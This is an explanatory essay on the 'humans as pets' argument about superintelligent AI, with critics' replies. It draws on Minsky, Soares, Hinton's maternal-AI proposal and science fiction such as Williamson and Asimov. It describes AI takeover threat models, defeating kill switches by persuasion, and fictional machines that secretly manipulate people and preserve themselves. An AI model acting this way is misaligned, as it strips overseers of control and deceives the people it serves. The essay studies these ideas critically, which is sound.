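# Would advanced AI keep humanity out of affection or appreciation? The pet and art-lover analogies and their critics

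## What the argument says and where it came from

Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans also expect humans to survive. They argue that an AI might keep humans because it was fond of them or found them interesting, just as people keep dogs that do no work and paintings they could burn for warmth. The idea is at least 50 years old. Its best-known version is credited to Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

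The journalist Brad Darrach (1970) printed the sentence about pets in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in Life magazine on 20 November 1970. In context, it reads as a warning. Minsky's group expected computers to design better computers, which would design better ones again, and Minsky told Darrach he was afraid the spiral could get out of control. He did not think anyone could simply pull the plug, because switching off a machine that ran a country's whole economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and the Russians were only about three years behind. Darrach then imagined a computer, in charge of the economy or the nuclear defences, that came to rank its own efficiency above its duties to people. Minsky added that once computers had control, humans might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance". The line about pets comes next. Darrach's following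 paragraph turns to what would happen even if "no such catastrophe" occurred, so the article treats life as a pet as a lucky outcome of a catastrophe.

Minsky may not have said this famous line. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gathered evidence against Darrach's article. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that AI researchers felt they were the victims of "outright lies". Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot in the title, recalled that his team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything, although the article opens with Darrach hurrying down a corridor after the robot. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

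Minsky protested too. The only disputed quotation that Muehlhauser's sources identify is a forecast that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, which Minsky later called "made up". McCorduck mentions a long rebuttal in which he denied "quotations" in the plural, but Muehlhauser had not found a copy, so we don't know whether Minsky also denied the remark about pets. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* credits him with saying, around 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", which is close to the opposite thought. Minsky also liked to provoke. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) recalls that before he met Minsky in 1993, a former associate of Minsky's begged him not to use any outrageous remark that Minsky would not repeat three times.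 Minsky may well have made the remark about pets, but the only witness was careless, and it was probably never a considered forecast.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a friendlier version of the comparison. In 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he had said that people would not face the prospect of smarter machines taking over for a long time, if ever. In his interview with Liversidge (1987), *Profile of Claude Shannon*, he said he thought machines might do almost everything better than people within a century or so. When Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, Shannon said he could very easily, and went on to describe a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

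Some popular versions of Shannon's dog comparison add another remark. TechRadar, for example, ends the sentence with "and I'm rooting for the machines". The interview ran in Omni magazine in August 1987, and a book later reprinted it in slightly different form. In the reprint, Shannon says he is rooting for machines earlier in the interview, when Liversidge asks whether the growing strength of chess computers depresses him. Joined together, the two answers sound like a wish to see humans brought low. The dog comparison on its own is part of a thought about friendship. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, based on a visit in 1989, reports that he doubted machines would take over.

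In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called the machines that would descend from the first AIs humanity's "mind children". Sparrow (2023) borrows the phrase in *Friendly AI will still be our master* when he asks how people could make sure those descendants stay sympathetic to humanity. Unlike dogs, which did not make their owners, people will have made the machines, and the image of a grown child invites the hope that the machines will care about their makers partly for that reason.

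Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak came to find the prospect of humans becoming pets comforting. He spoke at a technology forum in Austin, Texas, in June 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that the idea of machines in charge had once scared him, but that he now expected it to turn out "really good for humans", hundreds of years on. He told the audience that people would want to be "the family pet" and be taken care of all the time. According to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he had started feeding his own dog filet steak and chicken every night because he wanted to treat it as he would want to be treated.

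Wozniak's reasons are hard to reconcile. ITPro quotes him as saying that smarter machines will "realise they need us". Neowin's *Apple co-founder* paraphrases him as saying that the machines will be clever enough to see that humans have a place in nature. The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* quotes him as saying that humans are "at least the gods originally". But an animal its owner needs is livestock rather than a pet, and people hardly feel the reverence for a pet that they might feel for their makers.

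### The analogy step by step

These remarks are images more than arguments, but there is an argument behind them, and it concerns a particular kind of machine. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking and planning, which is close to the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. Bostrom thinks one could arrive quickly, because an AI slightly better than people at building AI could build a better one, and that one a better one still. Applied to such a machine, the analogy runs:

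1. People keep some things they do not need, because they value them.
2. A superintelligence would stand to people as people stand to those things.
3. So a superintelligence would keep people.

The second premise contains two claims. The first is that the machine would be far more capable than people and could do without them, which more or less follows from the definition of a superintelligence. The second is that the machine would like people, which does not follow from the definition, so the analogy has to assume it. Humans are further above wasps in ability than they are above dogs, but they protect dogs rather than wasps because they like dogs.

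Its defenders fill this gap in different ways. In the argument from affection, the AI feels for humans as an owner, a mother or a child does. In the argument from appreciation, it finds humans or their culture interesting or beautiful, as a collector finds a painting. The small-care argument requires only a slight concern for people, because sparing humanity would use so little of a superintelligence's resources.

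In all these versions, the AI values people for their own sake and wants them to exist whether or not it has a use for them. Being useful to the AI is a different sort of protection, which lasts only until something else does the job better. Wozniak's remark that the machines will need people describes this second sort, despite what he said about pets.

An AI might also keep people alive out of obedience to its instructions, without caring whether they live. Darrach's article already included a worry about relying on obedience. He reported that a computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that overrode its "ethical" instructions, and could do so without malice.

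Alignment is the task of making an AI's goals fit what people want or what is good for them. Some writers call it the Friendly AI problem. An aligned AI could keep people around because it cares about them or because it obeys them. The most hopeful version of the pet analogy suggests that alignment might not be needed, because an AI might grow fond of people even if nobody had succeeded in setting its goals.

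### Why an indifferent AI would not leave people alone

Whether an AI would feel affection or appreciation for people matters mainly because an indifferent one might harm them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that it would kill them. He limits this claim to an AI that is truly indifferent to people and has another goal that more resources would serve. He starts from a line by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

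Living things hold energy, which is why animals eat them. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre receives from sunlight in a day. An AI could use that energy to think faster or build faster space probes. Because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, a small gain in speed would let the AI reach more of them.

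Soares argues that Earth would not be safe just because it holds very little of the universe's energy and an AI could mine asteroids instead. An AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere) or took it apart would freeze the Earth without touching anyone. He adds that the AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and that the biosphere would be worth harvesting as long as it yielded more energy than the harvesting used.

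An AI might also act against humans to prevent rivals. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if humans alone never could. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to monitor them all while they tried to evade it. This motive would be most urgent when the AI had only just come to power, whereas it could deal with the Sun later.

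The strength of the case depends on how much the machine would gain, and Soares does not quantify this apart from the half-remembered figure. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that the gain is so small that even a tiny preference for people would outweigh it. Soares says that his account does not show that an AI would be indifferent. He believes that it would be, but on other grounds.

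Soares addresses the pet analogy directly when he answers the objection that people have not killed all the cows. He replies that cows are useful, and that people cannot yet take a cow apart and reassemble the pieces into something they would rather have. If laboratories learn to grow meat, he thinks the number of cows might fall sharply. He makes the same argument about trade between humans and machines, saying that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with a person once it could rearrange that person's atoms into a better trading partner.

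The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, and Soares grants that the remaining ones exist because some people care about horses and enjoy having them. So he accepts the principle behind the analogy, that an AI would not kill humans if it enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy whatever it could make from their bodies. But he objects that nobody yet knows how to give a machine that attitude. In his view, getting a machine to care even a tiny amount, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its own goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole of alignment.

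### Three questions

Soares and the optimists therefore agree that affection can save a species that is no longer useful. They disagree about whether an AI would develop such care. Their dispute is about motive, the half of the second premise that the definition of superintelligence leaves open. It depends partly on how developers train AI systems and how current systems behave. The small-care argument is part of the same dispute, because it is an attempt to defend the premise by lowering the amount of care required.

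Even if an AI did come to care about people, it might not preserve the ones now alive. Soares's condition, that the AI must prefer humans to anything it could make from them, is demanding. According to the replacement objection, an AI could get more of what it values from something other than living people. Someone who raises this objection can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because an AI might value what people are like without being attached to the particular people it found. The first premise is also open to doubt. People value pets, wild species and works of art, but the analogy takes for granted that they reliably keep them in good condition, which is a factual question.

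The argument concludes only that a superintelligence would keep people, so a critic can accept all of it and still ask whether their lives would be good. Minsky reportedly said that people might survive as pets if they were lucky, while Wozniak looked forward to it. Sparrow, who begins from Minsky's words, argues that people kept as pets would be unfree however kindly the machine treated them.

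## Machines that care for people in science fiction

Science-fiction writers described life in the care of machines long before Wozniak looked forward to it. Their machines keep people for different reasons, and what the people lose depends largely on the reason.

### Machines that enjoy human company

Science fiction's most detailed picture of friendly AI is the Culture, a society the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks invented for a series of novels that began in 1987. It has about thirty trillion members, some human and some machine, spread thinly through the galaxy. Nobody has to work, and people can switch off pain at will. Enormously powerful AIs called Minds run the starships and many of the artificial worlds where people live.

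The largest ships carry millions of people, but a Mind needs no crew. In his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks places the humans on board "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He gives the same status to drones, smaller AIs about as intelligent as a human, so both people and machines of modest ability are a kind of pet in the Culture.

Banks thought real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with the species that made them, although good design might make cooperation more likely. For most of the Culture's history, its AIs have designed one another within broad limits. Each must want to live, experience things and understand them, and must enjoy its own thinking. Humans and AIs began as partners. When the Culture first settled in space, its ships and habitats needed one another to survive and stay independent of the states and companies they had broken away from.

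Banks's most distinctive argument is that an intelligent machine would find the idea of endless self-copying mad and, worse, boring. A machine that copied itself without limit could eventually turn the universe into nothing but copies. Banks argues that interest comes from the unknown, so an intelligent machine would hate a universe that was uniform and perfectly understood.

Curiosity gives the Minds a reason to explore the galaxy and leave it varied, but not much reason to carry millions of humans around, because a curious Mind could study stars, alien societies or other Minds instead. In the novels, that reason comes from the Minds' character. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, compared the humans and AIs in three of the books and found that both have highly developed emotions. The Minds are good company for humans because Banks wrote them that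 way, which curiosity alone would not have guaranteed.

The humans mainly lose influence. Every citizen can vote in the Culture's referendums, but a machine usually carries out the result, and the humans involved are more liaison officers than decision-makers. On a starship, Banks writes, even the most arrogant craft "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. A commentator quoted in *The Culture*, a reference article on the novels, thinks Banks had no alternative, because a liberal society without a government could work only if someone put what was best in humans beyond corruption, and therefore beyond human control.

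The Minds use their power lightly. Anyone may leave the Culture for another civilisation, although they lose its technology. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) asks why a society with such drones would need a criminal justice system.

Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" (1967) describes a hoped-for future in which computers share a meadow and then a forest with animals. By the end, people no longer work and have gone back to live among their fellow mammals, with the machines watching over all of them. Brautigan doesn't explain why the machines would be loving, and readers still disagree about whether he was sincere. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used the phrase "Machines of Loving Grace" as the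 title of a 2024 essay about the good that AI could do.

### Machines that protect too well

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in the magazine Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947. Its hero, Underhill, sells simple household robots in a small town. A competitor opens a shop there, staffed by small black robots called humanoids. Their single Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They offer their services for free, replace police officers and bank tellers, and put Underhill out of business.

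To guard people, the humanoids then forbid anything that might be dangerous and watch everyone closely to enforce the ban. When people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains so that they can live happily under supervision.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids. One of his discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built machines that would help people and that no human could exploit. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' home world with a beam, but fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who afterwards has no memory of his old life and says he is happy. At the end of the story, Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

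The humanoids never turn against people. Their directive requires them to obey people as well as guard them, and when the two conflict, they put guarding first. Sledge also made it impossible for anyone to misuse his machines, which meant that nobody, including him, could correct them.

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said the story came out of the mood after Hiroshima, when people feared that well-meant inventions might have disastrous results. He had written in his notes that the perfect machine would prove "perfectly destructive". He noticed a more personal source only much later. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother, afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, kept him too long in a crib his father had built. The experience left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection" from people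 he could not hate, because he loved them. Williamson agreed with McCaffery's suggestion that the humanoids could stand for any protective arrangement that becomes constricting, even a seat belt.

In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard cites the novelette as an example of science-fiction writers commenting on one another's stories. The first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he had introduced in 1942, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Read strictly, the clause about inaction would justify most of what the humanoids do.

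Asimov took up the problem in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). In 2052 four great computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and war has ended. But Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small faults that should not occur. The steel industry is producing too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is doing badly. Several of the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley concludes that they are deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions and plans to outlaw the society.

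Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines are causing the faults on purpose. When an executive disobeys, the Machine adds the disobedience to its data and adjusts its next instructions so that disobeying them produces the result it wanted. The Machines have also widened the first law to protect humanity rather than each human. Because their destruction would do humanity great economic harm, they preserve themselves first, and they are gently easing their opponents out of positions of influence. One man whose factory fails becomes an engineer at the plant that put him out of business, with less pay and responsibility than before.

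The Machines won't explain any of this, because knowing it might make people unhappy. Byerley is appalled that humanity has lost its say in its own future, and Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, economic forces and war. "How horrible!" says Byerley. "Perhaps how wonderful!" says Calvin. She also supposes that humanity might be better off in a farming society with less culture and fewer people, in which case the Machines' devotion to humanity would require them to steer towards that, preferably in secret.

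The ship's computer in Pixar's film WALL-E (2008) keeps people alive without any sign of caring about them. Humans left a rubbish-covered Earth 700 years earlier and now live on a starship where machines do everything. They have grown so fat and weak that they spend their days in floating chairs, looking at screens. A robot brings back a plant, which proves that people could live on Earth again. The computer tries to get rid of the plant because it has an old order never to return. It tells the captain that the passengers will survive on board. He answers that he wants to live, not just survive, then struggles to his feet and switches the computer off.

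### A machine that satisfies a distorted version of human values

The AI in "Friendship Is Optimal" is more attentive than any of these protectors. The pseudonymous writer Iceman published the story online in 2012 as fan fiction based on the children's cartoon My Little Pony. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game from a studio run by Hanna, a leading expert on AI. She builds an AI to play the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia, and gives it one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", though it must also have people's consent.

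The AI offers to upload people's minds into the game, where they live as ponies. It creates suitable companions for each person, and these companions are complete people themselves. The residents get friendship and much of what they care about, and nobody enters without agreeing.

The need for consent protects people very little. TV Tropes notes that the AI understands human psychology well enough to arrange events until almost anyone would agree to go. People who stay behind watch civilisation slowly collapse, and the AI harvests resources throughout space, including from planets with intelligent life. Hanna's phrase about ponies made sense for a game, but it becomes a condition on every human life once the AI is powerful enough.

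Iceman intended the story as cosmic horror, but some readers took it for wish-fulfilment, and others had to explain this to them. The mistake is understandable because most of the horror happens outside the game or on the way into it, and the people inside have a life that some readers would like.

### The Culture in the debate about real AI

Several of the people building advanced AI admire Banks. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, list Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among his declared readers, and ask what draws right-wing libertarian billionaires to left-wing novels. Banks was open about his politics, writing in his essay that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market.

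Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has named SpaceX vessels after ships in the Culture novels. In the podcast episode *Elon Musk* (5 February 2026), he told Dwarkesh Patel that the novels are probably "the closest thing to what the future will be like" if it isn't dystopian. He also said that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He put his hope in giving AI the right values, and argued that an AI curious about the universe would want to see how humanity develops. When Patel summed up the position as "It just keeps us around because we're interesting," Musk replied that he was trying to be realistic.

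The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the example in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He wrote that the Culture is "not an equilibrium", meaning that such a society would not stay as Banks describes it, and that it is "a pretty dystopian outcome" even by Musk's standards. He hinted at his reasons, saying that the Culture's humans reliably die by suicide after fairly short lives, almost all of which are irrelevant.

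Banks's essay partly supports the point about stability. He says the Culture settled into a steady state thousands of years ago, but the mechanisms he describes regulate its humans. For example, people can easily change sex, so if one sex were treated worse, its numbers would fall until society noticed. Nothing comparable keeps the Minds friendly. They design their own successors, and the few AIs that turn out badly must choose between redesign, a more limited role and a form of exile. This works as long as most Minds continue to like humans and build other Minds that do, which Banks assumes they will.

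The claim about suicide fits the essay less well. Banks says that people usually live for 350 to 400 years, age quickly at the end and die. Only someone who hopes to live much longer would call that short. People could choose biological immortality, and some do, but most think death gives life its shape. That choice is suicide only if turning down a longer life counts as killing oneself.

Banks comes close to agreeing with Mowshowitz about irrelevance. He thought the Culture's humans would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty. They therefore rely on Contact, the small branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, to feel "vicariously useful". Most citizens rarely meet one of Contact's ships. Sparrow's objection to life as a pet would apply here too, since the Minds could overrule people whenever they chose.

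In the same interview, Musk also drew a lesson from 2001: A Space Odyssey, in which the spaceship's computer, HAL, kills members of the crew. Musk said HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith without letting them know what it was, so it decided to deliver them dead. He concluded that nobody should make an AI lie. Mowshowitz accepted this account of the plot but thought the lesson was that an AI may do what people ask for instead of what they want.

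### What a story can show

Stories are useful for finding the faults in a plan. Williamson shows how "Guard people from harm", which sounds like a sensible instruction for a powerful machine, could lead to the surgery. Hanna's instruction also goes wrong, though it seems safer because it mentions people's own values and requires their consent. Anyone who proposes a rule for a future AI can ask what would stop the rule from failing in one of these ways. The Culture is useful to readers who cannot imagine people living pleasantly among machines far more capable than they are, because it describes in detail how they might.

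Fiction is very weak evidence about whether people would survive a superintelligence. A plot needs characters, and most readers want some of them to be human. If an AI killed everybody in the first hour, the writer would have little left to tell. So a novelist writing about a superintelligence usually has to find a reason for it to leave people alive, however likely survival is in the real world.

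Smothering machines may be common in fiction partly because they make better plots, so stories about them call for similar caution. Williamson told McCaffery that fiction nearly always needs conflict, and that the most mature fiction usually sets an individual against society. A kind machine looking after contented people gives a writer little conflict. Banks dealt with this by setting much of the action at the edges of the Culture, where its agents meddle in other civilisations.

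Williamson said that the average science fiction author was more of a stage magician than a prophet, and might choose the least probable event because it was unexpected. His own sequel, The Humanoids, shows how arbitrary an ending can be. He first planned for the machines to win completely, and to tell the ending from the viewpoint of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. But his editor, John W. Campbell, had become interested in psychic powers and came up with an ending in which such powers defeat the machines. By Williamson's account, about fifty newspapers reviewed the book, and no two reviewers understood its ending the same way.

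An author also decides what a fictional machine wants, but what a real AI would want is disputed. Iceman later retracted "Friendship Is Optimal" as a prediction, concluding that the large language models behind today's chatbots work nothing like the AI in the story. These models learn about human values from text.

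## The argument from affection: humans as pets, children or parents of AI

Some people who make the argument from affection predict that an AI will grow fond of humans. Wozniak, for example, expected machines to look after people because the machines would be clever, not because engineers had made them kind. Others doubt that affection will appear by itself and want developers to build it in. If ordinary training produced no affection, the prediction would be wrong, but the proposal could still work if someone found a method.

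### Humans as pets

Pet-keeping shows that a clever species can grow attached to a much less clever one for little practical return. Owners pay for operations on old cats and grieve when the cats die. Nobody designed people to do this, so a defender of the analogy can say that affection across a wide gap in intelligence has already arisen once by accident and might do so again. Whether it would arise in AI depends on what causes it in people.

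People are fond of pets partly because they resemble babies. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz listed the features of infants that make adults want to care for them, including a large head, big eyes, round cheeks and clumsy movements. Puppies and kittens share many of these features. In 2019 a team led by the psychologist Juliane Kaminski reported that dogs have a muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which makes their eyes look larger and more childlike, and that wolves generally lack it. The team suggested that people had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows, probably without realising it.

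The psychologist John Archer based a general explanation of pet-keeping on such responses in his 1997 paper *Why do people love their pets?* Feeding an unrelated animal uses resources that the owner could have given to relatives, so natural selection ought to have discouraged it. Archer argued that pets exploit responses that evolved for relationships between humans, above all between parents and children, much as a cuckoo chick exploits the birds that feed it. Babyish looks start the attachment. It lasts because owners attribute human thoughts and feelings to the animal, and because a pet gives them company and security without judging them, which other people seldom do.

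An AI has no helpless young, so it has no parental response that humans could trigger by accident. A model trained on captioned photographs can learn which animals people find cute without wanting to care for them.

Companionship is a more plausible reason for an AI to keep humans. People want company because they are a social species, and a lonely person can get some of it from a dog. An AI would want company only if its training had made it sociable, like the Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels. Even then, it could talk to other AIs, which could keep up with it.

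A superintelligence would also be unlikely to misread people as owners misread their pets, since it would know how much a person understood. Unlike dogs, humans have jokes, plans and opinions, so an AI could like them for traits they actually have. But humans could also be harder to like, because they are far more critical than dogs and some of them would be trying to switch the AI off.

Archer's account partly supports the optimist, because it implies that care can spread beyond the creatures it evolved for. An AI trained to help its users might therefore come to care about people in general. But in humans, love of pets extends from a strong attachment to children and companions. An AI would first need some attachment of its own that could spread, and neither intelligence nor long acquaintance with humans guarantees one.

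Casting the AI as the owner is also odd. Over thousands of years people bred dogs to suit them, and developers now keep the AI models that people like and drop the ones they don't. In that respect today's AI is more like the dog. This is mildly encouraging, since dogs are fond of people, but it only supports the idea that developers could build affection into an AI, not that an AI would develop it on its own.

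### Humans as the children of AI

At a conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers make AI care for people as a mother cares for her baby. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he told the audience. According to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), he said that any smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.

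Hinton explained his reasoning later that year in an interview, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said an AI with almost any goal must first continue to exist, just as someone who wants to go to America must first get to an airport. He does not think people could restrain such a machine by force. A kill switch would fail because a machine more persuasive than people could talk the person in charge out of using it. If a much smarter AI wants to take over, it will be able to, so developers have to make one that does not want to.

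Hinton looked for cases in which something controls a much more intelligent thing, and the only one he knew of was a baby controlling its mother. He says the mother can't bear to hear the baby cry, her hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she "genuinely cares". He contrasts this with what he sees as the technology companies' plan, in which AI is a brilliant assistant and the boss gets the credit. Boran (2026), *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother".

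An AI that could rewrite its own code could delete its maternal instinct. Hinton replies that it would not want to. He says that if mothers were offered a way to stop minding when babies cry, most would refuse because they would realise it would be bad for the baby. This argument has some force, because an agent can only use its present goals to decide whether to change them, and an AI that cares about people will see that they would suffer if it stopped caring.

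However, the same argument applies to any goal the AI happens to have, so an AI with a slightly wrong version of motherly care would defend that version just as firmly. The argument also covers only changes that the AI makes deliberately and whose effects it understands. Hinton allows for failures. He said in Las Vegas that "most" of the AI mothers would keep the instinct, and he told TMTPost that if one went rogue, only other AI mothers could control it.

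Hinton has said much less about how to build the instinct, and he does not claim to have a method. In the interview he recommended choosing training data more carefully, because nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, but he added that this would not solve the whole problem. He also wants countries to set up research institutes to test ways of making their smartest AI not want control. They could share the techniques that worked without revealing how the AI worked. He thinks rival governments would cooperate on this because none of them wants an AI to take over.

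Hinton has continued to press the idea in 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes him as saying of superintelligent AIs, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October, he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last even if the AI could change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which relies on the news agency EFE. A year earlier he had seemed confident that they could. He told The Telegraph at the festival that "we're toast" if people don't make AIs really care about them.

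According to *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (Fabbretti, 2026), Hinton also complained that almost nobody was working on the problem. In an interview published on 20 November, he complained more broadly that people were not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

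A baby probably doesn't control its mother in the sense that matters here. A crying baby can get itself fed, but it has no say in where the family lives or what its mother does for a living. Hinton's own remarks support this. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton said in September 2026 that a "very benevolent" superintelligence would push people aside only when that was essential to its task, but that a much smarter AI would often take control anyway because that is how to get things done. The maternal model therefore offers humans care but little or no control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, objects to it for this reason. Boran reports that she called instead for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". Unlike most babies, the humans in Hinton's model would also never grow up and take charge of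 their own lives.

The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose argument Boran summarises, also objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how it behaves when its incentives change. Hinton would dispute that machines can only simulate caring, since he believes that current AI already has subjective experience. Fabbretti notes that many researchers disagree with Hinton, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him.

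An AI that reliably protected people would keep them alive whether or not it felt anything, so Thagard's point matters more as a warning about the evidence for an AI's affection. A woman's hormones and nervous system give people some reason to expect that she will love her child before she has done anything to show it. With an AI, they have only its behaviour and whatever researchers can learn about how it works.

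Some critics deny that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women do not bond with their babies immediately and that research often finds the bond develops over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea of a ready-made instinct and called it science. Hinton had mentioned in Las Vegas that mothers are also under social pressure.

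This criticism weakens Thagard's, because if parents partly learn to love their children, then care does not depend entirely on inherited chemistry, and a machine might learn it too. But it also makes Hinton's model look less dependable, since some parents neglect or abuse their children. Relatives or the state can step in to protect those children, but there might be nobody strong enough to intervene if a single superintelligence failed in the same way.

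Boran's main complaint is that the proposal is sexist, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Hinton could avoid much of this by speaking of parents instead of mothers, without weakening his argument. She also says that people need governance and accountability rather than AI mothers, but Hinton asks for these too. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*), and Ma reports that he wants the government to have independent evaluators test models.

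LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to Hinton in August 2025 that he had been proposing something similar for years. In LeCun's design, an AI can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within limits its builders hardwire. The two limits he put first were submission to humans and empathy. He compared such limits to animals' drives, and suggested that the human urge to look after weak and helpless creatures of other species might be a side effect of the drive to look after children. This suggestion is close to Archer's explanation of pets.

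Hinton and LeCun disagree about making AI submit to people, which Hinton considers hopeless if the AI is much more intelligent than they are. LeCun's design would keep people in charge as long as the hardwiring worked. Hinton's AI would keep protecting people after they had lost control, if its care was genuine. A developer could try to build in both obedience and care, but would then have to decide which took priority, as in Williamson's story.

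### Humans as the parents of AI

Children often become stronger and more capable than their parents and still look after them. Moravec's "mind children" might do the same. A defender of this hope can point out that the connection is more than a metaphor, because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about honouring one's mother and father, so an AI might learn that attitude too.

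Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that AI will care for humans as its parents in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They write that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species, and not even in all primates. Hinton's analogy, which casts AI as the parent, therefore relies on the more common kind of love.

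Yudkowsky and Soares attribute humans' care for their ageing parents to an unusual set of conditions. Human ancestors had large brains that used a lot of energy and a long childhood, so parents put a lot of effort into each child. They lived in groups, which helped them hunt large prey, defend themselves and learn from one another. Children could help with younger siblings before they were fully grown, and old people could still mind children and pass on vital knowledge. A person who kept an ageing parent alive therefore gained a helper for the rest of the family, and genes for doing so spread. Cultures that taught people to care for their parents also had an advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares think none of these conditions is likely to hold for an AI, which would have no young relatives for humans to help raise.

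This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that made things naturally love their makers. It is weaker against someone who expects an AI to pick up that attitude from human writing, because imitation can spread a trait after the conditions that first produced it have gone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be related to human ones, but in a strange and complicated way. Experiments on today's models are directly relevant to this dispute.

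Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a machine with something like filial love might be worse than one without it. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, yet people mostly care about things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sex and sweet food, and care little about spreading their genes. Similarly, an AI that developers trained to love its parents might care about something that merely accompanied that love in training. It could understand what humans mean by filial responsibility and still prefer its own version. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that freezes people as if in amber, one that keeps them alive against their will, and one that gives the last generation a modestly comfortable home, forbids it to have children and takes the rest of the universe.

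Hinton and his critics draw opposite lessons from natural selection. It produced mothers who love their babies, which Hinton counts as a success, and people who use contraception, which Yudkowsky and Soares would count as a failure. Both descriptions are fair, since the process works out well for the baby, whom the mother loves, but badly for the goal of spreading genes, which she may ignore. Developers train the AI, as natural selection shaped the mother, but they hope to end up in the baby's position. Unlike natural selection, they can say what they want and check whether they are getting it, although a clever AI may behave well only while they are checking.

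A defender might appeal to gratitude instead of instinct, and say that an AI would owe people something for creating it. But people are usually grateful for things that others did for their sake, and companies build AI to be useful and to make money. The AI would also owe this debt only to a few thousand engineers, or perhaps to everyone whose writing went into the training data, which still leaves out most of humanity. And grown children who honour their parents do not usually let them run their lives or give them everything they own.

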